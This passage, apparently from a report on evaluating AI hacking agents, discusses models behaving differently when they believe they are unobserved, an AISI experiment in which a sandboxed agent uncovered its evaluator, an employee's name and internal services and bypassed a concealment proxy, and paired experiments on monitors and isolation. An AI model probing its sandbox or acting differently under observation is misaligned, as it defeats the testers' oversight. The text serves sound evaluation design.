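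Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit that its incident might have caused harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answer. Interviews with a model after a test are therefore subject to the same kind of distortion as the test.

In a test of ability, a model that realises it is being tested distorts the results little as long as it still tries its best. The tester can therefore say openly that it is a test, without claiming that everything the agent can reach is simulated. In a test of behaviour, testers can report how many of the harmful runs included a statement that the setting was fake, as Anthropic did. This count is an imperfect guide, because models do not write down everything that affects their decisions.

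### What a sandboxed agent learned about its evaluators

An agent can also recognise a test from details of the sandbox. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment in which AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source coding agent, in a sandbox on its research platform and asked it to learn as much as it could about how and why it was there. At first, the agent's only connection outside the sandbox was through internal proxies to language models.

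The agent identified AISI from domain names in its network settings and security certificates. It inferred an employee's full name from a username in the container's settings, and found out which cloud provider and hardware AISI was using. With a single request to the model service, it obtained the names of more than a thousand customised models and used them to reconstruct an accurate timeline of AISI's research. It concluded that it was in a sandboxed evaluation, partly from what it already knew about AISI's work.

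AISI tried to remove the clues after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to get the same information. When AISI added a proxy to hide its internal addresses, the agent bypassed it and read AISI's name from certificates elsewhere. This was a failure of concealment rather than containment, but the two are related because an employee's name could help an agent deceive people, and a map of internal services could help it find a way out.

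The agent was told to investigate, so the experiment shows how much information was available, but not how often an agent would look for it. In a hacking test, though, agents explore their surroundings anyway. An agent that already knows which organisations run hacking tests needs only one of these clues.

Removing every detail from the environment may not work, because an empty environment can also suggest a test, as AISI points out. Replacing the details that reveal the test with ordinary ones is probably better. The tester could use a separate cloud account with neutral names, restrict the model service to the model under test, and add old files and half-finished work like those on a real computer. Decoys also need to look ordinary, because the model could recognize an obvious trap as a sign of a test.

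Testers can check how convincing the sandbox is by asking fresh copies of the model to inspect it and estimate the chance that it is a test. They should ask the same question about some real working environments, with the owners' permission and read-only access. If the estimates average 90% for the sandbox and 85% for the real environments, the model tends to judge any environment to be a test, and making the sandbox more realistic will not help much. If they average 90% and 20%, something in the sandbox is revealing that it is a test.

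### An experiment to measure the cost of each control

A tester can measure how much a control distorts the results by giving the same model the same tasks with and without the control, keeping the prompt, the token budget and everything else the same. Each task then provides a pair of results to compare.

| Control | Comparison |
|---|---|
| No live internet | Saved pages and packages, against read-only live access |
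| A monitor that ends runs | The score with and without the stops, from a single set of runs |
| Virtual machines | Containers inside a virtual machine, against a separate virtual machine for every run |
| A bare sandbox | An empty environment, against one with ordinary files and neutral names |

Measuring the monitor's effect on the results takes only one set of runs, because the tester can have the monitor record where it would have stopped each run without stopping any. The tester then calculates one score from what happened and another as if the monitor had ended the flagged runs. This method is safe only in a sealed sandbox where every target belongs to the tester. It would not work for a monitor that blocks single actions and lets the run continue, because a real block could lead the agent to change its approach.

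Pairing reduces the number of runs, because easy tasks tend to succeed under both conditions and hard ones tend to fail under both. In the earlier example, where decoys lowered the success rate from 50% to 40%, a tester needed about 390 runs in each of two unrelated groups, or 780 in total. The tester could instead run each task once with decoys and once without. If only the run without decoys succeeds in 15% of the pairs, and only the run with them succeeds in 5%, the tester needs about 155 pairs, or 310 runs, for the same chance of detecting the difference. At $168 each, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, the 310 runs would cost about $52,000.

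The saving depends on having many tasks of varying difficulty. Running one large range 155 times under each condition would not provide it, because every run would be equally hard. The tasks should also be neither too easy nor too hard for the model. If the model always succeeds, as GPT-6.2 Astra did on Zero Energy, a control could make its work much harder without changing the success rate. Recording time and cost as well would reveal some of the added difficulty.

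The tester should decide before the first run how to count stopped runs, and should randomise which condition each task is run under first. For each run, the tester should record success or failure, any out-of-scope actions, and any statement by the agent that the setting is a test. If a control leaves the success rate unchanged but doubles the number of runs with such statements, it would be fine for measuring ability but poor for observing behaviour.

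Live internet access is the hardest condition to test, because allowing it recreates the danger that blocking it is meant to prevent. The tester could compare results with and without access only on harmless tasks, such as installing unfamiliar software or finding the published description of a flaw. These tasks are the main legitimate reasons for giving a hacking agent access.

Using an older, better-behaved model would reduce the danger but not remove it. Five of the seven models in AISI's July test had no recorded violations in 44 runs combined, which is still consistent with a true rate of about 7%. A result from an older model also may not apply to a newer one. Removing internet access might hurt the newer model's performance less, because it can do without information the older one had to look up, or more, because it is better at finding and using what is online.
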